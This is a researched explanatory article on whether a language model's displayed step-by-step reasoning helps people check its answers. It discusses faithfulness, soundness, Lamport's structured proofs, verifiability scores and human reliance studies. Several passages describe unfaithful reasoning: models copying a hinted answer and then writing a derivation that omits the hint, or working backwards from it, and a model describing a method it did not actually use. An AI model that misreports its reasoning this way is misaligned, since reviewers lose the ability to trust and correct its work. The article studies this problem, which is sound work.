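# Verifiability of model reasoning: how step-by-step output affects reviewers' ability to check answers

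## What does it mean to check an answer by its steps?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use these models for school arithmetic, medical diagnosis and legal analysis, and whoever receives the answer has to decide whether to trust it. As a precaution, people commonly tell the model to write its reasoning before the answer, often as numbered steps, so that a reviewer can go through them. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*.

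A reviewer may want to find out whether the answer is right, or how the model arrived at it. The same text can settle whether the answer is right and still misreport where it came from, yet people often treat the two questions as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rest a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written steps are the model's actual reasoning. (A language model did the sorting, from excerpts, so the figure is rough.)

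### Reasoning before the answer and reasoning after it

Most language models generate strictly from left to right. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write the probability of a text as a product in which each token depends only on the tokens before it:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning is part of the input from which it produces the answer, so a mistake in the reasoning can carry over. If the model writes the answer first, it produces the answer from the question and the instructions alone, and the reasoning that follows cannot have affected it.

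Step-by-step prompting dates from 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples in front of a question for the model to imitate (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). This more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. When the examples gave the answer before the reasoning, the models did about as well as with no reasoning. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step", which raised one model's GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7% (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022).

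Both groups aimed to improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues also mentioned checking as a benefit. They called the chain an "interpretable window" that gives people a chance to see where the reasoning went wrong, but added that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They also read 50 chains that had ended in right answers and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the answer by coincidence. This result is encouraging, though the problems were simple.

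Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, but need not. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple probe of a model's internal activations predicted the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. A request for reasoning can also influence the answer, even if the reasoning comes afterwards. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. Accuracy was higher than with a plain direct answer in about 85% of 117 pairings of model and benchmark. The request must have caused the improvement, because the models answered before writing the justification.

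The rule does not apply to masked diffusion models, which fill in positions all over the reply in parallel, so a sentence's place on the page does not show when the model settled on it. Yu and colleagues found that one such model lost at most 14% of its accuracy when told to answer first, while a left-to-right model lost up to 67%. Diffusion models can also fix the final answer before the reasoning that precedes it on the page, as Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded in *Answer First, Reason Later*.

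Today's models usually write out steps without being told to. Developers train *reasoning models* to write at length before they answer, and the full text of that writing is called the *reasoning trace*. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found that average trace length ranged from 686 tokens for one open model to 5,716 for another. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 openly available models to show no working under any circumstances, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. Some long replies only restated the question. But the strongest model in the study, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gave long replies to about three quarters of the mathematics questions when asked for the answer alone. A judge model examined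 80 of those replies, and all of them contained a reasoning step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off in their current flagship models.

A reply that opens with its answer may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning that the reviewer never sees. Roytburg and colleagues left proprietary models out of their study because the developers release only summaries of the reasoning traces. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from the form in which a user sees it. A reviewer has only that visible form, the *displayed steps*, to work with. It may be the trace itself, a summary or a later write-up.

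### One problem in four layouts

Take a short word problem:

> A bakery bakes 6 trays of 24 rolls. It sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning and 20 more in the afternoon. How many rolls are left?

The correct answer is 16. Suppose that a model makes one mistake, in working out the three quarters, and everything after that is in order. The barest reply is the answer only:

> 12 rolls.

The same answer with its reasoning in free prose:

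> The bakery baked 6 trays of 24 rolls, which makes 144. It sold three quarters of those, or 112, in the morning, which left 32. It sold another 20 in the afternoon, which left 12.

As numbered steps:

> 1. The bakery baked 6 × 24 = 144 rolls.
> 2. In the morning it sold three quarters of 144, which is 112.
> 3. That left 144 − 112 = 32 rolls.
> 4. After the afternoon it had 32 − 20 = 12 rolls left.

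And as numbered steps that cite what they use:

> 1. The bakery baked 6 × 24 = 144 rolls. (Uses the question.)
> 2. In the morning it sold three quarters of 144, which is 112. (Uses the question and step 1.)
> 3. That left 144 − 112 = 32 rolls. (Uses steps 1 and 2.)
> 4. After the afternoon it had 32 − 20 = 12 rolls left. (Uses the question and step 3.)

Twelve is a plausible number of leftover rolls, so a reviewer who sees only the answer has to solve the problem from scratch. The other three versions contain the same arithmetic, including the same mistake in calculating three quarters of 144, which is 108. Numbering the steps lets the reviewer refer to a specific one. The citations show which steps depend on which, so the reviewer can see that an error in step 2 carries through step 3 to step 4 but doesn't affect step 1. Finding out whether any of this helps people catch the mistake requires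 experiments.

### Verifiability, soundness, faithfulness and legibility

*Verifiability* is how well the displayed steps let a reviewer tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turn this into a number. They have a rater (a person or another model) judge answers without the steps and have a rater judge them with the steps. The answers then fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judgment without the steps was right. In each group they take the share of correct judgments made with the steps, and the score is the plain average of the four shares:

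v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The equal weights prevent a rater from scoring well by accepting every answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything without reading it is also right 90% of the time. The measure does not assess how the model reached its answer, and it excludes any reasoning hidden from the user.

*Soundness* requires each step to be true or to follow from what came before. In the bakery solution, only step 2 fails. Steps 3 and 4 give the wrong number of rolls, but they follow from the steps they use. *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial from the nonprofit research lab Ought, builds a checker on the same idea. The checker gives a model the solution up to a given step and prompts it to evaluate whether that step is correct, assuming the previous ones are.

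Stated reasoning is *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the answer. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine, though it need not record every internal operation. They ask that the steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, that no critical factor be missing and that the steps be sound. They concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. They are right, because a faithful report of a bad calculation has to include its mistakes.

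The bakery problem shows how soundness and faithfulness come apart. Each row below is a different history behind a reply.

| What the model did | Step 2 reads | Answer | Sound? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated correctly and used the result | 108 | 16 | yes | yes |
| Miscalculated and used the result | 112 | 12 | no | yes |
| Copied 16 from a note in the prompt, then wrote a clean derivation without mentioning the note | 108 | 16 | yes | no |
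| Copied 12 from a note in the prompt, then worked backwards without mentioning the note | 112 | 12 | no | no |
| Wrote 112 but carried on with 108 | 112 | 16 | no | no |

A model working backwards from 12 can add the 20 afternoon rolls to get 32, then subtract 32 from 144 to find that step 2 must read 112. The result matches the honest miscalculation word for word, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by rereading. Barez and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4 and supplied an intermediate value that made the sum equal 4. They illustrate the silent correction in the last row with a right triangle problem, where the model gives the hypotenuse as 16 but then uses the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter.

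One example of a sound but unfaithful account involves the sum 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, got the answer partly from something like a lookup table for adding numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. A reader could use this valid method to confirm the answer, but the description left out the lookup. Because the model gave the description after the answer, the example provides little evidence about reasoning written beforehand, which researchers test in other ways, such as planting hints or altering the steps.

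For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled 1,183 chains of reasoning from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The strongest of the models were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains with a right answer unfaithful (23%), and 189 of the 393 with a wrong answer faithful (48%). They could not look inside the models, so they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps and contradictions. Those are partly defects of soundness, so the labels do not fully separate faithfulness from soundness. The models are also well behind today's best. Despite these limitations, whether an answer was right was clearly a poor guide to whether its chain was faithful.

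*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow the text. Roytburg and colleagues list several other definitions from earlier work, and their own metric measures how well a weaker model can finish a problem from part of a stronger model's trace. The narrow sense is more useful for keeping the concepts separate. The grading instructions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) define legibility as how well a human can follow the reasoning, and they explicitly exclude the quality of that reasoning. A chain in a language other than the user's can score zero for legibility and full marks for containing everything the model needed. The bakery solution is easy to read in English, although it is wrong. Translating it into Finnish would not change its soundness but would make it useless to most reviewers.

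### What the reviewer is trying to do

The simplest task is to accept or reject the answer. The bakery answer should be rejected, and a reviewer can work that out with a pencil, without seeing any steps. To locate the error, the reviewer must also find that step 2 is at fault. "Step 4 is wrong because 12 is wrong" would not count, since step 4 only carries forward the error from step 2. To correct the solution, the reviewer replaces 112 with 108 and redoes the next two steps, which gives 36 and then 16. Ought's tutorial suggests having a model do this by rewriting the faulty steps.

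Lim and colleagues split checking into more separate tasks. Their participants picked the step that contained an error, or answered that there was none or that they could not tell. Those who picked a step then named the kind of error and judged its effect on the final answer. On a separate problem, participants rated how much they would rely on the reasoning. To score the error reports, the researchers planted exactly one mistake in each flawed solution. It was either an incorrect calculation, like the one in the bakery example, or an incorrect premise, as if a line in that example said that the bakery baked 5 trays.

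Judging either the steps or the answer correctly can mislead a reviewer about the other. In the silent correction example, a careful reader finds the error in step 2 and may then reject the correct answer, 16. A reviewer who solves the problem independently accepts 16 but never notices the error.

Finding out why the model gave an answer differs from checking the answer because it depends on faithfulness. Suppose the bakery has built the model into its ordering software and the developer wants to prevent the next mistake. If the model miscalculated, giving it a calculator would help. If it copied the 12 from a stray note in the prompt, the developer would need to remove the note instead. Checking the arithmetic in step 2 shows that the answer is wrong, but not which repair to make.

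## Why might separate steps make errors easier to find?

If a model has read the question correctly and every step is sound, the answer that follows from those steps must be right. A reviewer can therefore check one step at a time instead of judging all at once whether 12 is the right number of rolls. In the bakery solution with cited steps, checking step 4 requires only the 32 rolls from step 3 and the 20 from the question. A reviewer who starts at step 1 can stop at the mistake in step 2.

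Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define this idea formally in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. The premises of a step are a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any one were removed. A step that contains its own mistake, like step 2 of the bakery solution, is a *native error*. A step that is valid in itself but rests on a wrong premise, like steps 3 and 4, is an *accumulation error*. Language models identified errors more accurately, by 6 to 16 percentage points, when they checked each step against only its premises instead of everything before it. This supports the mechanism, but the checkers were models, which are known to be distracted by irrelevant text.

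A reviewer can stop at the first error in a finished derivation. In a raw reasoning trace, the model may correct an error later, so the reviewer has to keep reading. *OPV* (2025), which describes an automatic verifier for long chains of thought, instructs the checker to accept a step if a later revision corrects it.

### Lamport's structured proofs

This argument arose in mathematics long before language models. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport made the case for numbered steps in *How to Write a Proof* (1993). He was proving algorithms correct, which takes little deep mathematics but a great deal of detail. In a later note on the paper, he recalled getting lost in a "maze of details", unable to keep track of what he had proved. Programmers handle complexity with hierarchy, so he tried structuring his proofs the same way.

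In Lamport's style a proof is a numbered list of statements. Each statement has its own proof beneath it, which is either a short justification naming the facts it uses or another numbered list. The last line of every list is the thing to be proved. His example shows that no fraction r has a square equal to 2. It assumes that there is one and derives a contradiction. Simplified a little, the top level reads:

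> 1. Choose whole numbers m and n with no common divisor above 1 such that r = m/n.
> 2. 2 divides m.
> 3. 2 divides n.
> 4. This contradicts step 1.

Step 1 has five smaller steps below it, and one of those has three more of its own. Readers need to look at these smaller steps only if they doubt step 1.

Lamport wrote in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) that readers of ordinary prose often cannot tell whether a sentence asserts a new fact or justifies the previous one, or which earlier facts support it. Numbering the steps lets the writer cite exactly the fact being used. The hierarchy of steps also shows where an assumption applies. An assumption made to prove step 3 holds only within that proof, whereas in prose it can be hard to tell where it stops applying.

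Lamport also reported finding errors with this method. While preparing a class, he had once found an error in a textbook proof by the mathematician John Kelley. About twenty years later, he returned to the proof because he wanted an example of one that was convincing but wrong. He read it repeatedly without finding the error, then began rewriting it in numbered steps and found it within minutes. When he and his colleague Martín Abadi rewrote the proofs for one of their own papers, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were true. In their next project, they discovered that some of their conjectures were false when they tried to write structured proofs of them.

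These are one enthusiast's recollections, with no comparison group. They also concern writing steps, not reading them. Lamport found Kelley's error by having to supply a reason for each line, after reading the proof had not revealed it. A reviewer of a model's answer receives lines that already have reasons attached, and may not get the same benefit. One mathematician told Lamport that even after writing a structured version of Kelley's proof, he could not find the error until he typed the proof up for Lamport to read. Lamport concluded that structure makes eliminating errors "possible, not inevitable".

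### What a check costs

Structured proofs seem to suit readers who have already decided to check them. In 1993 Lamport wrote that sceptical readers, who were looking for errors, much preferred structured proofs, while those who wanted to skim were less happy. One referee found a long structured proof "very tedious", but another, whom the editor had recruited specifically to read the proofs, found the hierarchy very helpful.

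Separate steps might make checking easier by reducing the mental load on the reviewer. According to cognitive load theory, which Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas review in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (2019), people can process only a few pieces of new information at once. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites two common estimates of the limit, about seven units and about four. Some of the load comes from the material itself, because a person has to consider several elements together. The rest, called *extraneous load*, comes from how the material is presented. A step with its premises attached could reduce both kinds, since the reviewer handles fewer numbers at a time and does not have to search for them. But this is a theory of learning, and applying it here assumes that it also holds for error-checking.

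Even an easy check takes some effort, and a reviewer can always skip it and accept the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In their account, people check when it takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves, or when a right answer is worth enough to them.

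Researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only its suggestion. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a 50 × 50 grid. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, instead of one cent, also reduced it. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

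One group received the route as a written list of moves, such as "left, up, right". This version was the most like a chain of thought, and every move could be checked. Yet people who saw the list overrelied about as much as those who saw no explanation. They had to keep matching words to positions in the maze. Sweller and colleagues would call this *split attention*, because the reader has to combine two sources, neither of which makes sense alone. A citation such as "by steps 3 and 7" can require similar effort when the reviewer has to look back up the page.

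One remedy is to repeat the necessary context in each step. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models write self-contained, cross-referenced steps to reduce cognitive load. The replies became about three times as long, from 345 to 1,089 tokens on average for the largest model. He did not measure cognitive load, and participants who read these replies judged answers no more accurately than those who read ordinary chains of thought.

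### Faults that no single step shows

In the maze studies, every wrong explanation contained a visible fault, but a model's steps can all look correct and still lead to a wrong answer.

Separate steps can make an error easier to find when a step depends on an unstated premise. Lamport gives the example of a four-sentence proof, from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*, that a function is increasing on an interval if its derivative is positive there. The proof starts by taking two different points in the interval. When Lamport wrote this as a numbered step, he could not justify it, because Spivak's definition allows an interval with only one point. The missing premise was that, by the definition of "increasing", it is enough to consider any two such points. Lamport's corrected version still used the Mean Value Theorem, which applies only to continuous functions, without explaining why this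 function was continuous.

To find such gaps, he recommends imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. Spivak's result is true and an expert can fill in the missing parts, so the gaps did no harm. In other cases, the missing premise is false. For example, subtracting the 20 afternoon rolls from the number left at midday assumes that the bakery baked no more at lunchtime. If it baked more, the subtraction is correct but the answer is wrong. A reviewer has no faulty line to mark because the assumption was never written down, and experiments have found that reviewers tend to miss omitted steps.

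A misreading of the question is harder still to catch by checking one step against another. Suppose the model takes "sells three quarters of the rolls" to mean that three quarters remain:

> Facts: The bakery baked 6 × 24 = 144 rolls. Three quarters were left after the morning. It sold 20 in the afternoon.
> 1. Three quarters of 144 is 108, so 108 rolls were left at midday.
> 2. After the afternoon, 108 − 20 = 88 rolls were left.

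The arithmetic is right, and both steps follow from the facts at the top. Only someone who compares those facts with the question will see that 88 is wrong. Schröppel's format also opens with a summary of the question, which is convenient but gives the reviewer less reason to go back to the original wording.

### How large should a step be?

A step that is too large is almost as hard to check as the whole solution. For example, a reviewer would have to redo most of the calculation to check "Of the 144 rolls, 12 were left after the day's sales," even if it were a numbered step. Lamport blamed most errors in structured proofs on writers not breaking the proof into small enough steps. He advised them to expand a proof until its lowest-level statements were obvious, then go one level further.

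Steps can also be too small. The bakery solution could split 6 × 24 into 6 × 20 and 6 × 4, then add the results in a third step. A child might find this useful, but most adults would just have three lines to read instead of one. Sweller and colleagues describe an *expertise reversal effect*, in which guidance that helps beginners stops helping experts or even hinders them. They also report that redundant information can make learning harder, because people spend effort working out that it contains nothing new. The right step size therefore depends on the reviewer, as Lamport accepted for proofs meant to convince someone else.

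Language models sometimes divide a proof into too many steps. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a system that writes hierarchical proofs in TLA+, a formal language Lamport designed. The proofs were generally well structured, but some included trivial calculations that the argument did not need. These extra calculations make little difference to a proof-checking program. *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a reply to one of Lamport's formal proofs, recommends a separate exposition for human readers, on the grounds that a text meant for both people and machines is harder to read.

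Arranging steps in a hierarchy lets readers skip detail. Lamport suggests about 4 to 10 steps at each level, with as many levels as the proof needs. A flat numbered list has only one level, so every extra step makes it longer for all readers.

### More steps, more false alarms

Each additional step also gives the reviewer another chance to object to something that is correct. The following calculation is an illustration with assumed rates, not a result from an experiment. Suppose that a reader wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, and that each of these false alarms is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a sound chain of n steps is then:

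1 − 0.97ⁿ

That comes to 11.5% for 4 steps and 30.6% for 12. Now suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong, that the reader flags 80% of those, and that all the right answers have sound steps. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | 4-step chains | 12-step chains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers flagged | 103 | 276 |
| Share of flags that are real | 44% | 23% |

With 12 steps, more than three quarters of the reader's objections are mistaken. Even if the reader caught every wrong answer, only 27% of the objections would be correct, because right answers are so much more common. Someone who has to investigate each objection may soon stop taking them seriously.

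The same difficulty arises in a worked example from Ought, where a model checked a correct four-step solution to a problem about cookies. The model gave the steps probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83 of being right, each assuming the earlier steps were right. Multiplying these gives the whole solution only an 18% chance of being correct.

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A reader who misunderstands one step may also object to three others that use it, which produces four false alarms but only one wrongly flagged chain. Readers also differ in how often they raise false alarms. If half of them flag 6% of sound steps and the other half flag none, the average is still 3%, but readers wrongly flag about 26% of sound 12-step chains instead of 30.6%. Both effects make the simple calculation overstate how often readers wrongly flag long chains.

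The calculation also keeps the reader's error rates fixed as the number of steps grows. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, so a reader may raise fewer false alarms per step and catch more real errors, but a tired reader may miss more towards the end. If each step of a 4-step solution is split into three, the reader has 12 steps to check, and the false-alarm rate per step has to fall from 3% to about 1% to keep the number of wrongly flagged solutions the same.

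## Do people judge answers better when they see the reasoning?

The direct test is to give some people only an answer, give others the answer with its reasoning, and compare their judgments. The argument behind much of this research comes from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They held that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone, because most do not let the person verify the answer. The maze studies fit this view, since people could easily check the highlighted route but not the written list of moves.

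Explanations can also lead people to rely on wrong answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had people fact-check claims with a model's help, and wrote in their paper's title that models help "except when they are convincingly wrong". People relied more on the model when it explained its answers, even when it was mistaken. The experiment had only 16 people in each condition, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Researchers have since run larger experiments with newer models.

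Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant, whose replies the researchers had prepared. The replies varied in whether they were right, included supporting details and had clickable sources. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Fok and Weld's argument would explain the difference, since a source gives the reader something outside the reply to check it against.

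People in the study relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation, so reasoning can expose an error if the fault is visible in the text. However, the contradictions occurred naturally in the models' replies, and those replies may have been weaker in other ways too.

### Scoring the reviewer

If people accept more right answers and more wrong answers after reading the steps, they have become more trusting without becoming better judges. Zhu and colleagues' balanced verifiability score, v_bal, is designed to separate greater trust from better judgment. It is the average, across four groups of answers, of the share of verdicts that are correct when raters see the steps. The table gives those shares for three invented raters.

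| The answer is | Verdict without the steps | Careful reader | Accepts everything | Repeats the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept (mistaken) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Reject (correct) | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Reject (mistaken) | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Accept (correct) | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| **v_bal** | | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

The careful reader scores (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.75. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, because they judge only the two groups of right answers correctly. A rater who ignores the steps and keeps their first verdict also scores 0.5.

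In a real example, Zhu and colleagues had three small commercial models rate answers that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, gave to exam questions from many subjects. The four shares, in the table's order, were 0.29, 0.68, 0.59 and 0.94, an average of 0.63. After reading the reasoning, the raters accepted 71% of the wrong answers they had accepted without it and 32% of those they had rejected. Some of those reversals may have a cause other than the reasoning, because the raters could write a few notes before the first verdict but had to give the second immediately.

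Zhu and colleagues tried to improve the answers of three open models, whose scores started at 0.73 to 0.78 for mathematics but only 0.63 to 0.69 for factual questions. They suggest that a reader can check a calculation for consistency using what is on the page, whereas a factual explanation contains further claims that each need checking. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that sources help.

The score measures how well raters do when they can see the steps, but not how much the steps help. A mathematician who ignored the steps and solved every problem would score 1. Measuring how much the steps help requires comparing the same kind of rater with and without the reasoning.

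### Who gains from the steps

Zhu and colleagues compared how well 19 university students judged answers with and without the reasoning. The 40 answers were to competition-style problems from MATH500, a standard collection. All the students had passed a screening test in which they judged worked solutions. Each then judged eight answers without the reasoning and eight with it, with at most four minutes per answer and no scratch paper or calculator. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% of the time with it.

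That gap amounts to four judgments out of 152. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly nine percentage points, so the study is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. It rules out a large benefit for students like these.

On the same 40 items, when the model raters had to reply with only yes or no, their accuracy was 55.0% without the reasoning and 84.8% with it. They did just as well without it, at 85.0%, when they could first write up to 256 tokens of their own working. With both the displayed reasoning and their own working, they reached 90.8%.

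| Rater | Answer alone | With the reasoning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% | +29.8 |
| Models, own working first | 85.0% | 90.8% | +5.8 |
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% | −2.7 |

A model that must judge an answer in one word has no room to do the calculation, so it can judge little more than whether the number looks plausible. Showing it the steps supplies that calculation. A student who can solve the problem has already done the calculation, so the steps help only when they correct a mistake in the student's own work. They can also do the student more harm, because a persuasive derivation can change a judgment that was correct.

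Part of the contrast comes from how Zhu and colleagues picked the items. They chose ten for each of the four groups based on immediate verdicts on the answer alone, so those verdicts were wrong for about half the items. This selection largely fixed the models' starting accuracy near 50%, leaving them plenty of room to improve, but it did not do the same for the students.

The study also aimed to show that models can stand in for people as raters, because nearly all the published v_bal scores come from models. When the reasoning was shown, agreement between models and students had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues call this high, though many researchers would call it moderate. Small differences in v_bal between models may therefore not hold for human readers.

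### Readers who cannot solve the problem

The students in that study could often check an answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could not, so they recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from India's engineering entrance exam. These problems require more physics, chemistry and mathematics than most high-school graduates know. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

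There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer and one addition, which was either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
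| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for traces don't support this. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers, and their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. They accepted the same share of wrong answers, so the trace did not help them catch errors. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better, but even these raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four percentage points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

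Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer. This may be because the objections give a reader who cannot solve the problem something specific to consider. Arguments on both sides also differ from a chain of thought, which normally argues towards a single conclusion.

Before each problem, participants said whether they could solve it. Among those who said they could not, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who thought they might solve it given time, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 61.7%. Among those who said they knew the answer, it fell from 80.0% to 63.6%. These subgroups are small, especially the last, but they show the same pattern as Zhu and colleagues' study, with reasoning helping most when readers have little else to base their judgment on.

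Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the reasoning had helped. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right in 55.8% of their judgments. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and were right 66.7% of the time. They rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

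### Solving a problem with the model's help

In everyday use, people often work on a question alongside the model instead of marking its answer right or wrong. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of use in a preregistered experiment with 559 people. Participants worked on ten logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test, with an AI chat window beside the questions. The researchers picked problems on which the models scored exactly five out of ten, so a participant who copied every answer would also have scored five.

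People who saw only the model's answer solved 6.18 problems on average. Those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11, which is no real difference. The researchers had predicted that reasoning would raise scores, but trust rose instead, from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale.

A third group saw a full reasoning trace and solved only 5.46 problems. This group also used a different model, because GPT-5 does not release its full traces, and had to press a button to see the final answer. Either difference, or the length of the trace, could have lowered the score. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5, and it is closer to commercial products.

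The experiment also tested how well people could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones by asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each problem. The average rating was 6.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in the answer-only group and 6.2 points higher in the summary group. People in every group were overconfident, believing they had solved about eight problems, and seeing the reasoning did not correct this.

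### Length, tone and the appearance of thought

If the content of the steps often doesn't change how well people judge answers, length may be one reason for the extra trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence reduced this overestimation.

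Longer reasoning could still help reviewers find errors, even if it also raised their confidence. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 working professionals to judge a model's replies to 15 critical-thinking questions. The replies ran from 42 to 150 words. The researchers put an error in seven of them by changing the final conclusion and leaving the reasoning before it intact, so a reader could catch the error just by noticing that the conclusion did not follow.

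| Length of the reply | Flawed replies judged correctly (95% interval) | Sound replies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length replies may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence is thin. They sorted existing replies by length instead of writing each one at three lengths, so only seven flawed replies covered all three categories, and one unusually obvious error could explain the higher score at medium length. The low scores are more informative. Every flawed reply contained sound reasoning that contradicted its conclusion, yet people did little better than chance at medium length and worse at the other two. Some noticed the problem, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". Nobody judged the answers without the reasoning, so the study cannot show whether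 seeing it helped or hurt.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions and varied only the reasoning. For example, both versions of one answer said that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version began by placing Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning.

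So readers did notice some of the faults. But the answer about Miami was correct either way, so anyone who rejected it because of the false step misjudged the answer, even though they were right about the reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers when the output ended with a sentence expressing confidence in the reasoning and 84% when it ended with one expressing uncertainty. This closing sentence had a larger effect than the flaw did, although it gave readers nothing to check. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or at the press of a button made no significant difference.

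Reasoning can sway people even on commonsense questions, where they hardly need it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to such questions were. The ratings shifted when people saw a model's arguments for or against an answer beside it.

None of this requires the displayed steps to be the model's actual reasoning. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used a raw trace from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that a model had rewritten as three reasons for the decision, with instructions to make the text read as if the writer were still working things out. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the arguments that a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the real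 traces.

### Doctors

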